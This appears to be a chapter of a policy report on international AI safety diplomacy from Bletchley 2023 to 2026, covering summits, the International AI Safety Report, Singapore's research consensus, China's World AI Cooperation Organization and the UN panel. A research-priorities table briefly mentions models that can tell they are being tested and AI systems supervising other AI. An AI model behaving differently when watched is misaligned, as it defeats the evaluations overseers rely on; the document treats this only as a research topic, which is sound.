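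Companies complicate these forums because they own most of the systems that officials want to make safe, and they can join or refuse independently of their governments. The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 are a good test of how rival states behave when companies take part.

### Inviting China to Bletchley

British officials first described their AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park as a meeting of "like-minded countries" and then invited China, according to the Financial Times. News had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. He denied the allegation. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended the invitation by saying Britain could not keep its people safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations", HuffPost UK reported.

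Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak, her successor as prime minister and a fellow Conservative, to cancel China's invitation to the summit. According to The Independent, she wrote that Beijing regarded AI as "a means of state control" and that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit.

Sunak's government kept its invitation to China but reserved the second day of the summit for a smaller group of "like-minded" representatives. On the first day, 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). They agreed that the most advanced AI carried particular safety risks, including misuse and loss of control. China's delegate, a vice minister, also attended the second day, but the organisers did not advertise it, according to a news report copied on the blog plawiuk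 (2023). China did not back the agreement on testing AI models that came out of the second day, and its technology ministry declined to say why. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions.

Sunak appears to have survived the controversy, as Gill concluded soon afterwards in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. Truss's prediction is hard to test because the declaration contained almost no commitments that a country could break.

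China's attendance at the Bletchley summit may have had more effect in Beijing than at the summit itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and articles, argues that including senior Chinese figures in the summit helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though still less important than economic growth. It also credits the 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which some Chinese experts signed, so it is unclear how much the summit itself contributed.

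### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Each of the next three summits produced a different list of signatories.

| Summit | Who signed the widest text | Who did not | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | China stayed out of a separate agreement on testing | Risks from the most advanced AI were the main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain | China | Governments and companies promised to work on risk thresholds |
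| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU | United States and Britain | Safety was a condition for benefiting from AI, with no new protocols |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None of the leading AI powers | General principles and voluntary initiatives |

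China did not sign in Seoul and is not known to have explained why. Some Chinese companies still joined OpenAI, Google and others there in promising to publish how they would measure severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), three Chinese firms made this promise. One was Zhipu, which the US government put on its Entity List eight months later. A multi-stakeholder forum can therefore obtain a promise from a company whose government has not signed, but the promise does not protect the company from a rival government's trade restrictions.

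Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Britain found the text too vague, with a spokesperson saying it did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The Trump administration disliked the whole direction of global rules. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and thought people worried too much about safety.

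China, by contrast, signed the statement and sent a vice-premier as Xi's special representative, far more senior than the vice minister it had sent to Bletchley. The statement suited Beijing because it was mainly about development, with safety and trust as conditions for it. Concordia AI, which took part, thought the summit had failed to produce concrete safety measures like those from Bletchley and Seoul. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner for AI safety, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards". He said the delegates should at least have dealt with the dangers that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues had described the month before in the first International AI Safety Report.

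Commentators disagree about who pushed safety aside at the Action Summit. An opinion article in The Straits Times argued that France set the tone but American pressure was the main reason discussion of risks moved to side rooms. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* notes that the EU was also backing away from its strictest proposals. American pressure cannot explain everything, because France had named the meeting an "Action Summit" before Trump won the 2024 election.

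The United States rejoined the signatories in New Delhi, endorsing the declaration along with China. But at the same summit the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration required so little of governments that his statement did not contradict it. Organisers can attract more signatories by requiring little, but a long list gathered this way is little evidence of whether rivals agree on safety.

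Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists safe and responsible use as one of the summit's two priorities. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Company leaders have gained more direct access to heads of government. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. A month later, the new AI for Good Global Commission brought company executives together with heads of state and UN officials. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both meetings and names no executive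 from a Chinese company at either. These forums bring together governments and companies, but mostly from one side of the rivalry.

### A scientific report that governments do not control

The countries at Bletchley also asked for a shared account of the evidence on AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. Its designers had to involve governments closely enough that officials would read it, without letting them bargain over its findings.

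Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on a draft of the report but does not write it. Bengio, who chairs the report, leads a writing team of more than thirty experts. Outside specialists review the early chapters, and then the panel, senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society read a combined draft. The writers consider the comments and use those they find appropriate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers had full discretion over the content and that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

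Governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown later but also lets them fight over its wording. The International AI Safety Report does without this approval so that its writers can work faster and control the text. It also makes no policy recommendations, so a government can nominate an adviser without accepting any rule.

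The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although the 2025 edition had named its Commerce Department. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether it objected to the findings or was withdrawing from another international project. The report lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an announcement on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), gives the same total, so the list is complete.

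Although the American government withdrew, scientists from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied reviewers. China's government nominated an adviser. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers, and a Concordia AI researcher joined the writers, but no Chinese company appears among the industry reviewers. The report may therefore be weaker on what happens inside Chinese laboratories, whichever governments support it.

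The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and its secretariat sits in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). There is no sign that British officials changed the findings, but a suspicious government could still portray the report as a British project rather than an independent one. Joint funding from several countries would make that claim less plausible.

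### How Singapore brought both sides together

Singapore chose the narrower task of agreeing on what scientists should study. A government can accept a list of research questions without admitting that its companies' products are dangerous or promising to restrict them. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, held the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and the second on 18 and 19 May 2026.

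The regulator involved people from both sides instead of trying to represent them itself. Of the fourteen members of the 2026 steering committee, five came from organisations based in China, four from American ones, three from Singapore and two from Canada. Staff from Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation co-founded by Tegmark, joined the regulator's secretariat. One of the three lead writers worked at Harvard, another at Cambridge and the third at Concordia AI. People from each side could therefore object to a sentence before the participants saw it.

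More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in their individual capacities to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The list of contributors includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. It also includes officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and an Indian ministry, but nobody who worked for the American government.

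In 2025 the participants sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. In 2026 they added societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The table gives examples of the research they now want.

| Area | Research they want |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks | Tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it |
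| Building trustworthy systems | Ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open models so that users cannot easily put it back |
| Controlling systems after release | Ways to check AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems |
| Societal resilience | Faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders and shared reports of serious incidents |

The second item matters particularly to rival states. The scientists estimated that the best open models were only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, so a safeguard that works in one country is of limited use if people can download an unprotected model from another.

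They also compared American, Chinese, Singaporean and European approaches to AI agents, which are systems that can act without a person directing each step. From these they drew ten principles for companies, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The principles go beyond research priorities, but they cover practices that many companies already want because unreliable agents are hard to sell.

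Singapore's neutrality and its choice of subject both helped it bring these people together. Companies could discuss safety methods without negotiating over chips or revealing much about their unreleased models. But that choice also limited what the meeting could achieve. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues admit that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better research is not enough without stronger incentives to use it. No government or company is known to have changed its research budget because of either document.

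Agreement between Singapore's priorities and other expert statements should not count as separate confirmation, because the people behind them overlap. The four founders of IDAIS all sat on Singapore's steering committee, and one of them, Bengio, also leads the international report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. His presence makes the projects easier to coordinate, but it also gives a government that distrusts him or his views a reason to distrust all the projects.

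### The institute network and China's association

After Bletchley, several governments created AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. An international network of these institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members wanted to compare methods and test models together, which requires more trust than attending a summit. China had no equivalent institute at the time and stayed out. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and described its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

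Chinese experts announced their counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It united existing institutions, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. By using a coalition, the government avoided choosing one of them as the leader.

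Singer and colleagues found that the association's main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leaders claimed official support. Singer and colleagues thought the claim credible, but the association's exact relationship with Beijing was unclear. This ambiguity gives Beijing deniability when the association talks to foreign institutes.

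The association does not do its own testing and may have no authority to order a member to do it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test models jointly. An outside institute would probably do better to approach one of the members that runs tests, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The institute would still have to assess the quality of those tests, which Singer and colleagues say is sometimes unclear.

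China was outside the institute network but still had some contact with its members. In September 2025, participants from the Chinese, Canadian and Singaporean institutes joined panels at AI Safety Connect, an event during the UN General Assembly meant to encourage discussion of red lines. The United States belonged to the network, but Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke at the event.

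### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has set up an organisation of states, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories promised to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

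The other founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kazakhstan, but no major Western economy. Beijing had considerable influence over the wording. Lingua Sinica's *Activity Category* traces the commitment to a "people-centered approach" back to Xi's proposal for governing AI, announced in October 2023. Countries that dislike Western drafts may prefer this, but they have joined an organisation whose language came from China, the other leading AI power.

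Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement at the end of July, as EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) shows. In November Xinhua reported that China had become the first to ratify it and that there were now 38 founding members. Russia adopted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

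Experts at a private discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, described the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, with few African participants. The claim about African participation is wrong or at least badly put, since Lingua Sinica's list of the original 29 includes ten African countries. The criticism about commitments is stronger. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, but no known clause obliges China to test its models or report accidents.

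Many governments may care more about the training. When the UN consulted governments, companies, scientists and others before its own meeting on AI in 2026, only governments ranked building national capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A poor country with few AI engineers has reason to accept help from China even if it has no interest in China's rivalry with America.

The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by June 2026, including India, Germany and the EU. Experts at the July discussion complained that it, too, lacked a public plan. Many of its members wanted reassurance about access to American models because Washington had put export controls on Anthropic's latest models on 12 June.

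Neither organisation is mainly about safety, and a country can belong to both, as Kazakhstan does. Kenya joined China's organisation after helping to found the institute network, and it also nominates an adviser to the International AI Safety Report. People from such countries could be useful in an unofficial dialogue because they already deal with officials and experts on both sides.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

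The United Nations tried to include everybody. Its member states set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss what governments should do. A UN advisory body proposed the idea in September 2024, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*.

Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which has forty members from all five UN regions. It presented its first findings in July 2026. The chairs declined to recommend policies for fear of politicising its work. But a country can still object to a scientific panel that makes no recommendations. The United States had already opposed UN efforts to govern AI in September 2025 and voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

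The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, scientists and civil society. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Some experts at the later July discussion valued the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global rules, while others thought it had remained abstract. The panel has a three-year mandate, but only one more meeting of the dialogue is scheduled so far, in New York in May 2027.

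The table shows the position of the two leading rivals in each forum.

| Forum | United States | China | Other members or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Founding member | Outside | Eight other countries and the EU at its launch |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No government nominee | Government nominee | Nominees from 28 other countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
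| Singapore exchange, 2026 | Company staff and academics | Company staff, academics and state researchers | Participants from 11 other countries |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Founder and host | 37 other founding members |
| Pax Silica | Founder and leader | Outside | 24 signatories in all by June 2026 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Voted against the panel's membership but attended the dialogue | Takes part | Open to all UN members; the panel has forty experts |

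The experts who met in July doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as accidents involving open models or risks to the financial system. Unofficial dialogues can help with this because a small group can work on the details before 193 countries discuss them.

### What governments and companies adopted

On the five levels of outcome, the UN dialogue has so far produced contact. At the Singapore meetings, experts agreed on shared terms and a text. The summits produced texts that governments adopted, but signing a declaration is a weak form of adoption if it requires no policy change. The World AI Cooperation Organization has a founding treaty but has not adopted any detailed safety rule that an outsider could check.

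The evidence of adoption is better for the International AI Safety Report. Experts at the July discussion said that its categories of misuse, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole now appear in Chinese AI law, and that California drew on the report for its rules on reporting AI incidents. The remarks were anonymous, and California also used its own expert report, so it is unclear how much difference the international report made. Still, the remarks link the report to particular laws, which nobody has managed to do for most joint statements.

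The Seoul summit offers the best evidence that these forums change what companies do. Companies there promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they would handle severe risks, in time for the Paris summit. Several published one shortly before Paris, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before Seoul, but the public deadline probably led others to follow. Publishing a framework is a limited change, however, and a company can still revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

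The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul are not known to have published frameworks by the deadline. But in December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had accepted voluntary commitments from CAICT that are similar to the Seoul ones. CAICT asked them to report on their safety teams and tests by March 2025, and pointed them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI notes that the Chinese commitments put less emphasis on deciding when a risk is too great. Engineers from both countries could usefully discuss how to decide this, since the companies have already accepted much of the rest.
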